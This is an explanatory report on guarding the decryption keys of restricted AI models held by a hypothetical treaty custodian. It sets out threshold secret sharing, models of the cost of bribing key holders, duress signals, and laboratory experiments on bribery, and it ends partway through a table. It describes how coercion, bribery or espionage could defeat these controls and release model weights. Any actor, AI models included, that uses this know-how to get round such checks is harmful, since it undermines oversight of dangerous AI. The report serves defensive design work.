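# Coercion, bribery and insider compromise of international custodians of AI model keys

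## What an international key custodian would hold and who might attack it

An international custodian of AI model keys would be a treaty body that holds the secret codes needed to unlock restricted AI models. No such body exists. The idea comes from proposals for states to limit advanced AI by agreement. Governments that signed such an agreement might keep encrypted copies of some models too dangerous for general use, rather than delete them all, for safety research or for an emergency. They might give the keys to an international staff, or to people in several countries, so that no single government could open the models alone.

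That arrangement would make a small group of people very valuable to anyone who wants a restricted model. They could take a bribe, give in to a threat against their children or secretly work for an intelligence service. Someone could also bug or hack their offices without their help. No direct evidence shows how likely any of this is or which precautions would work. The indirect evidence comes from groups that already rely on several people to guard a key, a weapon or a secret, including banks, nuclear forces, intelligence agencies and the volunteers who help protect the root key of the internet's address system.

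### Weights, keys and approved chips

An AI model's capability lies mostly in its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how AI companies could stop others from stealing weights. The weights are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the data, the engineering and the computing time. RAND cites estimates that the computing time cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished file avoids these expenses. To run the stolen model, they would need computing power, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights,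 and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

Encryption makes a model's weights unreadable without a key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, while a frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more, at least thirty billion times as much. Several of the defences that RAND recommends for weights, such as capping the rate at which data leaves a server, depend on the weights being this large. They don't stop the theft of a key, which fits on a slip of paper. Size also matters for side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions. RAND reports that many experts think these leaks are too slow to extract a whole set of weights, but an attacker can use them to get the key.

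Organisations with valuable keys keep them in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it without revealing it. Key holders usually don't know the key itself. Each has a smart card or a password, and the module acts when enough holders present theirs. Under a threshold rule, written k-of-n, at least k of the n holders must do so. The module makes the key very hard to copy, but it does not protect against misuse by the holders, since a card works the same way whether its owner is willing, coerced or bribed.

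Designers can also lock a model to particular chips. In rough outline, the manufacturer gives each approved chip a private key that never leaves the chip. When the holders approve a use, the chip sends a signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded. The custodian's module checks the statement, then encrypts the model's key so that only this chip can recover it. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. Engineers call this confidential computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a version for rival states that want to test each other's models, in which the chip would run only code that both sides had approved and neither side would see the other's secrets.

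The weak point is the chip's own private key. Scher and Thiergart discuss this problem for chips that report their location to inspectors, and note that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. In the same way, an attacker with the chip's key could make an ordinary computer pose as an approved chip and receive the model's key. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. In mid-2024, RAND called confidential computing feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production, and recommended developing HSM-like devices for AI work.

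### What the treaty proposals provide

Published proposals describe the hardware and voting rules of an AI agreement in some detail but contain much less about the staff.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on AI chips. The council is deliberately small because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent.

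*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closer to describing a custodian. It would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. For training runs in the monitored range, the agency could ask a state for checkpoints (saved copies of the model), including the finished model, so it could come to hold a collection of other countries' models. The article on training commits the agency to "robust security practices" for guarding them and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. The article on the agency sets a four-year term for the director-general, requires a two-thirds council vote for appointment or recall, and lists seven technical divisions. None of these is responsible for the agency's own security,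 and the article has no rule on vetting or protecting staff. The draft is offered as an illustration by people who say they are not policymakers, so the gap is not a serious fault, but it does show where work has yet to start.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that each AI chip carry a second processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that can prove what the chip has done or block prohibited uses. An international body would agree on the design, oversee production and decide which chips count. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a hidden backdoor. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency had weakened two American encryption standards, and they expect suspicious states to insist on developing a new design together. If states cannot do that, two blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would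 lock whenever the two outputs differed. A third country could then trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude.

That scheme protects well against a dishonest manufacturer but not against a dishonest official, because a properly authorised command produces no mismatch between the two processors. The usual remedy is shared approval. Aarne and Petrie treat consensus among approvers, or alternatively a supermajority, as a protection against abuse when the rules on the chips change. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action taken through the chips. Both proposals assume that the approvers decide freely.

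People appear in these proposals mostly as sources of information. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which depend on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to look for cheating and report it to the international body. The agencies that helped to police such a treaty would therefore be the ones best equipped to recruit somebody inside the custodian. An early custodian would also have to rely more on its people, because much of the hardware has yet to be built. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around the chip-based layers until there is substantial further research, and Scher and Thiergart say most of their mechanisms need years of development.

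### Disclosure and denial

An attacker may want to get a custodian's key used or copied without permission (disclosure) or to prevent its authorised use (denial). Denial could involve destroying shares of the key or detaining enough holders that the rest fall short of the threshold for using it. Precautions against one kind of attack often make the other easier. For example, requiring more holders to agree before a model can be unlocked means a thief must corrupt more of them, but it also lets a saboteur block access by stopping fewer.

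Disclosure is the graver harm here because replacing a stolen decryption key does not protect a file the attacker has already copied. When a bank finds that someone has copied a payment key, it issues a new one and rejects anything that arrives under the old. But once an attacker has both an encrypted file and its key, the attacker's copy stays readable even if the custodian re-encrypts its own. RAND cites a commercial precedent in DVD encryption, which became permanently useless after a decryption key was accidentally exposed. It also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the holder of a stolen weight file can run the model, retrain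 it for other purposes and profit from it without doing any research.

A stolen model would normally lose some of its value as better ones replaced it. A treaty that froze progress would slow that loss, since the locked models would remain among the best anyone had.

Besides the key, an attacker needs the encrypted file and either approved hardware or a way to imitate it. If a holder gives away a key, changing it helps if the custodian finds out before the file has leaked. It is therefore worth keeping the key and the file apart, with different people in charge of each. Ordinary thieves would then have to steal both and still find machines to run the model. The treaty draft would help a little by requiring monitoring of every cluster above the capacity of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. But it would leave a set of fifteen unmonitored, and at 80 gigabytes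 each, fifteen chips have 1.2 terabytes of memory, which is enough to run some very large models.

Some attackers already meet the extra requirements. Under most of these schemes the data centres stay on the territory of the member states, and a government that hosts the encrypted file and the approved chips has everything except the key. Corrupting a single group of holders would therefore be worth most to the parties to the treaty, or at least the large ones.

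Denial is easier to detect and usually easier to repair. The custodian learns of it the first time an authorised request fails, and it can appoint new holders as long as enough shares survive. If too few survive, the model is lost, and replacing it would cost roughly as much as training it again. A treaty with a training limit would also have to grant an exemption for this. Some members might not mind the loss, and a state that wanted the model locked for ever could see denial as a success. RAND's benchmarks also put security well ahead of availability. At the highest security level, they call for an irrecoverable key policy, meaning that there is no back-up route to a lost key. However, RAND set out to prevent theft and left attacks on availability outside its scope, so its ratings don't indicate how often anyone would attempt denial.

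### Four ways to reach a key

Coercion, bribery, recruitment and espionage against the institution can all lead to a stolen key. They differ in whether the key holder wants the attack to succeed and whether the custodian would notice it.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Does the holder want it to succeed? | Would the custodian notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Threatens the holder or someone close | No | Often, if the holder goes missing or can send a signal; a quiet threat against a relative may leave no trace |
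| Bribery | Offers money or another benefit for an act | Yes, once the holder has accepted | From its records, or because somebody reports an offer |
| Recruitment | Runs a member of staff in secret for years | Usually, though deceit or pressure may have started it | Rarely, and late |
| Espionage against the institution | Hacks, bugs or enters the custodian without a holder's help | No; the holder knows nothing of it | Only if it looks for intruders |

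An unwilling key holder is still on the custodian's side and can use a duress signal, a code that appears to comply with the attacker while secretly raising an alarm. The signal is worthless against bribery because a holder who wants the attack to succeed won't use it. Vetting is more useful there. Checks on debts, loyalties and foreign contacts may identify people who would sell a key, but they do little to predict how an honest person will respond to a kidnapper's threats. Neither measure does much to stop an attacker from eavesdropping with a hidden microphone.

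How much time the custodian has to change a compromised key depends on whether it notices the compromise. It may learn of a kidnapping within hours, but a recruited employee can wait to act until the encrypted file is also within reach, by which time it is too late to change the key.

Real cases will not always fit a single row of the table. RAND describes how attackers can create their own leverage by paying someone, say, $1,000 for a favour that looks harmless, then explaining that it was a serious breach and threatening exposure unless the person keeps helping. The bribery has then become coercion and, if it continues, recruitment. Attackers can also hide who they are. An intelligence officer may pose as a business partner, an academic or an activist, with a story that fits the target's convictions. RAND's example is an employee who thinks AI progress should be slower and hears of a scheme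 that would supposedly slow it. Staff of a treaty body would presumably believe in the treaty, so an attacker who pretended to be exposing a member state's cheating might win their willing help more easily than by offering any sum of money.

### Who would attack, and with what means

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources of a single operation, and had experts rate how feasible each attack method would be for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table summarizes the class definitions and includes four of the 38 methods.

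| Attacker class | People, time and budget | Bribery | Extortion | Planted job candidate | Breaking secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One person, weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
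| 5. Top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

By these figures, people are easier to compromise than the device. A crime syndicate is unlikely to break into a hardware module but has a good chance of bribing or intimidating someone who can use it. RAND rates even a top-priority state operation at only 3 out of 5 against secure hardware, but at 5 for each of the three human methods.

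The comparison somewhat favours the hardware, because the experts assumed an average technology company with only the most basic security, plus any particular defence that an attack method targets. The hardware scores therefore reflect the module's protection, while the human scores assume no serious vetting or joint control. A careful custodian should do better than the 4s and 5s in the human columns. It is hard to say from this source how much better, because only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialised in insider threats, and opinions on human intelligence varied widely. There was more agreement that insiders are a significant risk. Each score also describes a single attempt, and RAND believes that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 class 4 operations a year.

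Criminals would mostly want money, either from a buyer or from the custodian. Companies have a commercial motive, and RAND puts industrial espionage outfits in class 3 with the syndicates. They may not need to approach an individual. RAND uses the term "organisational leverage" for investments or grants that look innocent and later become a means of pressure. A treaty agency has no investors, but its members pay its budget, and the draft treaty would let states add voluntary contributions for safety research. The number of interested parties is also likely to grow. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, which gives more actors a reason to acquire it. This may increase the threat to a custodian in some ways and reduce it in others, since some of these actors will find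 it cheaper to build their own model than to corrupt several officials.

A second group of experts, in the 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, named human intelligence as the threat to algorithmic insights that worried them most. These insights are the techniques behind AI progress, and a researcher can give them away in conversation. Weights are harder to leak this way because nobody can memorise a terabyte. A key, or the password to a module, is much more like an insight, so the finding probably applies better to a custodian than to the weights themselves.

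Each attacker class has a matching security level, which lists the measures RAND thinks necessary to hold off that class. Level 2 includes no measures against insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Level 3 adds an insider-threat programme, limits access to fewer people, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and the vetting of investors. To protect insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two-person access at level 4, along with compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, so that irregularities surface while the usual person is away.

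Personal protection for people who handle sensitive material appears only at level 5. That is odd, because RAND's experts rated extortion at 4 for crime syndicates, which are two classes lower. Cost may be the reason, since a company cannot guard the homes of hundreds of engineers. A custodian with a dozen or so key holders could afford protection at a much lower level.

RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community. A company can ask its own government for that help, but an international custodian would have to ask its members' intelligence services, the strongest of which are themselves class 5 attackers.

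## What theory says about bribing and coercing the holders of a shared key

If one person holds the key, an attacker needs to corrupt only them, and if that person has an accident, the model can be locked permanently. Giving copies to more people makes loss less likely but theft easier. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) addresses both risks by dividing the key into n shares, so that any k of them can rebuild it but k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

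Ordinary locks can also require a minimum number of people to be present, but they are impractical. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. They would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each scientist one number.

### How the shares work

The simplest case uses a straight line, which any two points determine. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer, the person or machine that splits the key, picks a slope at random, say 3, and gets the line y = 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Holder 1 receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. Holder 2 receives the height at x = 2, which is 13 reduced to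 2, and holder 3 receives the height at x = 3, which is 16 reduced to 5.

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret together. Between their points the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 at that slope gives the secret, 7. Holder 1 alone has only one point, and exactly one line joins it to each possible secret from 0 to 10. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. For a threshold of three the dealer uses a parabola, for four a cubic, and so on. Real keys need a much larger prime than 11.

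The threshold arithmetic is the same whether the shares rebuild the model's key or only activate a hardware security module, but the two arrangements differ in practice. If the shares rebuild the key, any k holders can meet anywhere and do it on a laptop. If the shares only activate a module, the holders also have to reach the module, which can record who took part. Shamir described an early version of the module arrangement, in which a company's cheque-signing machine reads any three executives' magnetic cards, forms the signing key and destroys it after use.

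### Trading disclosure against denial

When any k of n holders can reconstruct a key, an attacker must corrupt k of them to disclose it or n − k + 1 to block its use, since that leaves only k − 1 who can still act. Under a 5-of-7 rule, a thief needs five holders and a saboteur needs three, and a 3-of-7 rule reverses those numbers. The two numbers always add up to n + 1. Shamir suggested n = 2k − 1, which makes them equal, so with seven holders and a threshold of four, either attack takes four.

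Aarne and Petrie face this choice in their rules for AI chips. Their basic version requires every approver, probably a major state or bloc, to sign any change. This protects each approver from rules the others aim at it, but a single refusal stops any change, including a safety restriction that everyone else wants. The alternative is to require a supermajority, k votes out of n. A state could then block a rule alone only if it held at least n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) They expect major states to bargain for that many votes, which would restore the veto.

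A veto is more dangerous in their design because the rules expire, after three months in their example, and a chip without current rules locks down. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring all approvers to sign a change but only a majority to extend the existing rules. With three approvers, a majority is two, so two of them could still threaten the third with a shutdown.

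A custodian could separate its decisions in the same way, for instance by requiring five of seven holders to open a model but only four to replace a holder who has died. An attacker would then target the lower threshold, because four corrupt holders could appoint an accomplice as the fifth. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, found the same problem, that measures which improve availability also create paths to abuse, across 77 published systems for recovering lost keys, most of them for cryptocurrency. Only three of the 77 had been through a user study, so the literature has much more on the protocols than on how people behave when using them.

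### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose a custodian has seven holders and each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. The chance that exactly three are compromised is 35 (the number of ways to choose three from seven) × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or 0.36%. Adding the much smaller chances of four, five, six and seven gives a 0.38% chance that at least three are compromised. The same method gives the rest of the table.

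| Rule | Holders needed for disclosure | Chance of disclosure | Holders needed for denial | Chance of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 0.38% | 5 | 0.0006% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 0.019% | 4 | 0.019% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 0.0006% | 3 | 0.38% |
| 7-of-7 | 7 | under 0.0000001% | 1 | 30% |

Since disclosure is the graver harm, 5-of-7 looks like a good bargain. Requiring all seven does not.

The disclosure column is, if anything, too pessimistic, because it counts any five compromised holders as a theft. A holder who works for a foreign service and another who has taken money from a gang are unlikely to pool their shares. Denial doesn't require coordination. If one holder is in hospital, another is in detention and a third is in a dispute with the custodian, that is enough to block a 5-of-7 key, even if no attacker planned it.

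All of these figures assume that holders are compromised independently of one another. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that one state can press five of the seven at once, perhaps because they or their families live there. The chance of disclosure under 5-of-7 then rises more than 1,600-fold, from 0.0006% to about 1%. Practically all of the risk now comes from that one state, and requiring five holders rather than four hardly affects it.

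Adding holders does not help if the state's reach grows with the group. A 10-of-14 rule with ten holders within reach still has a disclosure risk of about 1%. Moving holders out of reach helps a great deal:

| Holders of a 5-of-7 key that one state can press at once | Chance of disclosure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.002% |

If the state already controls four holders, it still needs one of the other three, each of whom has the original 5% chance of being compromised. The risk falls roughly tenfold for each additional holder the state still needs. A custodian is therefore better off with seven holders, of whom no state can reach more than a few, than with twenty who mostly live in two capitals.

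Holders of different nationalities can still share a weakness. If seven holders all work at one headquarters, they depend on one host government, and if their smart cards come from one manufacturer, the cards could share a flaw. The rule for using the key can require agreement from holders in different groups. Shamir's scheme allows weights, such as three shares for a company president and one for each executive, and later cryptographers generalised it to rules about which holders must agree, such as five holders with no more than two from any one bloc. Such a rule helps only if holders who could be pressured together are in the same bloc.

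### What it costs to buy k holders

Dispersing the holders does less to prevent bribery, because an attacker can bribe people who have no connection with each other. In a simple model, a holder who accepts a bribe b is caught with probability q, and then forfeits the bribe and suffers a loss L, which covers the job, pension, reputation and years in prison. The holder gains on average by accepting if (1 − q)b is greater than qL, so the lowest acceptable bribe is qL/(1 − q). The attacker bribes the k holders who will accept the least.

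If L is $5 million for everyone, the prices are as follows.

| Chance of being caught | Price per holder | Three holders | Four holders | Five holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.56 million | $1.7 million | $2.2 million | $2.8 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million | $25 million |

A crime syndicate with the $1 million per operation that RAND assumes could not afford any of these. A leading cyber power's routine operation, at $10 million, could bribe five holders at the lower detection rate but not three at the higher one. $25 million is 2.5% of the $1 billion budget of a top-priority state operation, and well under the cost of the computing time for GPT-4. To raise the price of bribing five holders to $1 billion, the custodian would have to catch about 98% of those who took a bribe.

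Increasing the chance of detection is still the most useful change to make. Raising the threshold from three to five increases what the attacker must pay by two-thirds, and doubling the penalty doubles it, but raising the chance of being caught from 10% to 50% multiplies it by nine.

A threshold can also improve detection if catching one bribed holder exposes the others. If five bribed holders each have a separate 10% chance of being found out, this link raises each holder's chance of being caught to 41%, and the cost of bribing all five rises from $2.8 million to about $17 million. A module that logs which cards opened it would create such a link. The attacker also risks approaching someone who refuses and reports the offer. If one holder in five would report it, an attacker who approaches five has only a one-in-three chance that none of them does. An attacker who can identify the likely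 sellers beforehand will have better odds.

Real holders also differ in how much it takes to bribe them, and the buyer needs only the cheapest. Under a 5-of-7 rule, spending money to make the two most incorruptible holders more reliable doesn't raise the total price. That money is better spent on a holder who has debts or is about to retire. A state can lower the price further by offering a bribed holder a safe place to live, since someone beyond the reach of the courts has less to lose. The model also leaves out conscience and ideology, which would lead some people to refuse any sum and others to help for nothing. It takes experiments to learn how people respond to actual offers.

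### Higher pay and heavier penalties

The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government could keep its enforcers from taking bribes. One of their answers was to monitor enforcers and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed. In the bribery model, high pay raises L.

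Paying holders extra to deter bribery works poorly without good monitoring. Suppose a custodian pays seven holders $200,000 a year more than they could earn elsewhere, for ten years, at a total cost of $14 million. On the first day, each has an extra $2 million to lose. With a 10% chance of being caught, this adds only $1.1 million to the price of bribing five of them. With a 50% chance, it adds $10 million. The effect also fades over time, because a holder in the last month of the contract has almost no future salary to lose. Becker and Stigler used a two-period model, which brings out this end-of-career problem, and also considered requiring enforcers to post a bond that they would lose for misconduct. A pension that depends on a clean record serves the same purpose and is easier to ask of an international official.

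Their second answer was to give enforcers a share of the compensation that victims claim. The nearest equivalent for a custodian would be a reward for reporting an attempted bribe. The reward would have to be large enough to compete with a serious bribe, but not so large that holders invented offers to claim it.

None of this deters a holder who acts under threat. A coerced holder compares the expected penalty, qL, with the harm the attacker threatens. If the chance of being caught is one half and the holder stands to lose $5 million, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, and few parents would let their child die to avoid it. Raising L to $50 million would change few parents' decisions, and a court is unlikely to impose that penalty on someone who acted to save a child.

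Heavy penalties can help an attacker. The small-favour trap that RAND describes works better the more a holder would lose by exposure, so a custodian that dismisses people for any unreported contact makes them easier to blackmail. The obvious remedy is to severely punish people who sell a key but treat people generously when they report a mistake or a threat, even if they report it late.

### An attacker who moves from holder to holder

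If the shares never change, an attacker can copy one this year and another the next, without having to corrupt k holders at the same time. Suppose the 5% risk applies to each year and the attacker keeps every share it gets. After ten years, each holder has a 40% chance of having had its share compromised, and the attacker has a nearly 10% chance of having at least five of the seven.

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studies this kind of attacker in computer networks. It shows that a network can still compute correctly even if a virus infects every machine at some time, provided it infects only a limited fraction in any one round. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applies the idea to shared keys. At set intervals the holders exchange their shares for new ones, which makes the old shares useless without changing the key. For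 a key that lasts five years, weekly renewal cuts the time an attacker has to collect k shares from five years to one week.

In the small example, each of the three holders picks a random line through zero, with slopes of 1, 6 and 9, and sends each of the others the line's height at that holder's position. Each holder then adds the heights of all three lines at its own position to its old share. The slopes sum to 16, or 5 modulo 11, so the shared line changes from 7 + 3x to 7 + 8x. The secret is still 7, and no one has had to reassemble it, but the shares are now 4, 1 and 9 instead of 10, 2 and 5. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gets 8, which is wrong.

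If shares were renewed annually and each compromise ended with the year, the ten-year risk in the example would drop from nearly 10% to 0.006%. The second condition is hard to meet when the holders are people. Herzberg and colleagues assume that the operators can remove an intruder from a machine by rebooting it, and Ostrovsky and Yung assume that detection keeps pace with infection. Staff can't be reset this way, so a holder whom an intelligence service has recruited receives the new share along with everyone else and passes it on. Renewal is therefore a good defence against stolen cards, hacked computers and one-off bribes, but to defend against recruitment, a custodian must also replace the people.

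Holders must destroy their old shares, because k shares from the same period can still rebuild the key years later, and former holders may be cheaper to bribe than current ones. Smart cards that never reveal their contents reduce this risk. The scheme by Herzberg and colleagues also requires that fewer than half of the holders be corrupt in any period and that enough honest holders remain to rebuild the key. With seven holders, its full guarantee covers a threshold of four shares but not five.

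### Catching the holders who sell

The bribery model depends mostly on the chance of detection, which some cryptographic work tries to raise. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises on the internet for shares of somebody's secret, offering $100 a share and a collection method that supposedly leaves no evidence of who sold. A company that stores one of the shares might reason that its share is useless unless others sell too, and that if they are selling, it may as well take the $100.

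In Shamir's scheme, a leaked share cannot prove in court that its holder sold it, because the owner who dealt the shares knows them all and could have leaked it to frame the holder. Goyal and colleagues therefore build each share from two parts, one that only the holder knows and one that lets the dealer trace a leak. A tracing procedure can then identify at least one seller with some probability and produce evidence for a judge, given the buyer's collection method, the submitted material and the device that combines it. A dishonest dealer cannot fabricate that evidence, even with the help of all the other holders.

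To trace the sellers, the owner must first obtain the buyer's material through an arrest, a sting or a resale. Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, consider fewer than k sellers whose shares go into a device that reveals the secret once somebody adds the missing shares. The investigator can trace the sellers by feeding the device inputs and watching its outputs, without opening it. Hoffmann (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, credits Boneh, Partap and Rotem with the first practical constructions. Farràs and Guiot (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures*, extended the method to rules about which holders must agree. A custodian would need this kind of rule to require agreement from holders in different blocs.

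Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, showed that devices that defeat the tracing in all the earlier work are easy to build, and proposed stricter definitions with new constructions that meet them. Under any construction, though, if k holders sell, the buyer can rebuild the key and has no need to keep a device that anyone could examine. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) excludes groups of that size for the same reason. Tracing could catch a holder who offers a share to criminals or to an undercover investigator, but it would do little against a government that quietly buys five shares and keeps the results in its own building.

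*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) deals with groups that do reach the threshold. In its scheme, any unauthorised reconstruction gives at least one participant a proof of it that they can take to a judge, which could be a program on a blockchain that confiscates the others' deposits. Each conspirator then has to worry that another will turn them in.

Conspirators could avoid leaving proof by using multiparty computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Dziembowski and colleagues counter this by making the reconstruction depend on a very large number of hash calculations, which are quick on a single machine but impractically slow when several parties compute them jointly this way. One conspirator therefore has to do the work alone and ends up with the proof.

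They say the method fails if one adversary controls k holders, since that adversary has nobody to betray it. A state that has bribed or coerced five holders and reconstructs the key itself is such an adversary. They also had temporary secrets in mind, such as sealed bids that become public after an auction, which tie up deposits only for a while. A custodian might have to hold deposits for decades.

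Conspirators can also agree to binding penalties for anyone who informs. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no whistleblowing scheme is then unconditionally secure, even if informers are anonymous and can identify everyone involved. If each holder puts down a small deposit, however, the scheme can protect against colluders who put up roughly k times as much, where k is the number of holders needed to use the key. For a 5-of-7 key and deposits of $1 million, that would be about $5 million. This is a real obstacle for a gang, but a state can easily afford it and can also threaten informers with prison.

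### Signalling under duress

The best-known duress signal is a panic password, which the victim types instead of the normal one. Clark and Hengartner (2008), in *Panic Passwords*, analysed how an attacker could defeat it. They assume the attacker knows about the system, watches the victim type, can demand a second attempt and can choose at random between the passwords the victim reveals.

Under these assumptions, a real password and one panic password are enough only if a single alarm would ruin the attack, as with a burglar who can't leave before the police arrive. If the attacker just needs one genuine login, they can make the victim log in twice with different passwords, and one of them will be real. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account for a time after someone enters two different valid passwords within a short period. The lock must not depend on which password came first,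 or the attacker could use it to tell them apart. This stops a robber at a cash machine, but against an attacker who can wait, the victim needs a practically endless supply of panic passwords that are easy to invent under stress, such as any five dictionary words other than the right five.

A silent alarm that still grants access comes too late for a model key, because the attacker may copy the key or the weights within minutes. The panic password has to delay or withhold access as well. A false key is a poor decoy, since the attacker can try it on the encrypted file and see that it fails. A time lock that delays every use of the key by a few days works better. Because the delay always applies, the attacker learns nothing from it, and the custodian gains time to act on the alarm.

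Thresholds make duress signals much stronger, because only one coerced holder has to use the panic password to raise the alarm. If an attacker coerces five holders and picks at random between each one's two passwords, the chance of getting five genuine ones is 1 in 32. The attacker's best response is to threaten later harm, such as hurting a relative if the operation fails for any reason. A holder may then decide that raising the alarm is more dangerous than complying.

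Holders could also give the attacker false shares, but if the attacker collects more shares than the threshold, the extra ones can expose the lie. In the earlier example, a fourth holder would have the share 8. If holders 1, 2 and 4 give their true shares and holder 3 gives 6 instead of 5, three of the points lie on one line and the fourth does not, so the attacker knows who lied. *Deniable Secret Sharing* (Canetti, Damgård and colleagues, 2025) proves general results of this kind. A minority of holders cannot pass off false shares as part of a complete and genuine set, even if they coordinate. If they do not coordinate, no scheme can reliably hide who is faking whenever the threshold is lower than the number of holders. Kidnapped colleagues in separate rooms can't coordinate, so they have to send the signal to the module or the custodian rather than hide it in what they give the attacker.

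The strictest definition of success comes from research on electronic voting, where a coerced voter must be able to do what they want without the coercer being able to tell. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) argues that resisting a last-minute coercer requires a secret agreed beforehand. A custodian would therefore have to issue duress codes when it appoints holders and rehearse them, since a holder under threat will probably not remember a code they last saw three years ago. There is little evidence on how well people use such codes. *ARMOR* (2026), a proposal for strengthening password systems, includes a variant that logs the user in normally and raises a silent alarm, but lists it as an extension that has not yet been evaluated.

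## Experiments on bribery and joint control

The calculations in the previous section assume that key holders weigh a bribe against the risk of getting caught and decide independently. Economists and psychologists have tested both assumptions in laboratory experiments, where volunteers could offer, take or refuse small bribes, and found little support for either. In several experiments, people deciding together took bribes more often than people deciding alone.

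### The bribery game

Most of this research builds on the game in *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 2002). One player represented a firm and the other a public official, although the instructions called them player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribery. In each round the firm could pay a fee of two talers, the game's currency, to offer the official one to nine talers. An official who accepted received three times the offer, because money means more to an official than to a large firm. The official then chose between option X, which gave each player 36 talers, and option Y, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30.

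If the firm offers 6 talers and the official chooses Y, each finishes the round with 48, 12 more than without the bribe. But the official can get 54 by keeping the money and choosing X. A firm that expects this will offer nothing, so there should be no bribery if everyone is purely selfish. The buyer and seller of a stolen key have the same problem, because neither can take the other to court.

Abbink and colleagues recruited mostly students at the University of Bonn and ran three versions with 18 pairs each. The pairs stayed together for 30 rounds, and players earned about €17 on average for an hour and a half. In the first version, option Y harmed nobody. In the second, it cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers, more in total than the pair could gain. The third version kept this harm and added a 0.3% chance, each time an official accepted a bribe, that both players would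 lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999, published in final form in 2004) then repeated the third version with 54 new participants, who each had a randomly chosen partner in every round.

| Version | Average bribe offered (talers) | Rounds in which the official chose Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, no harm to others | 4.58 | 65% |
| Same partner, harm to others | 4.52 | 65% |
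| Same partner, harm, 0.3% risk of losing everything | 2.93 | 43% |
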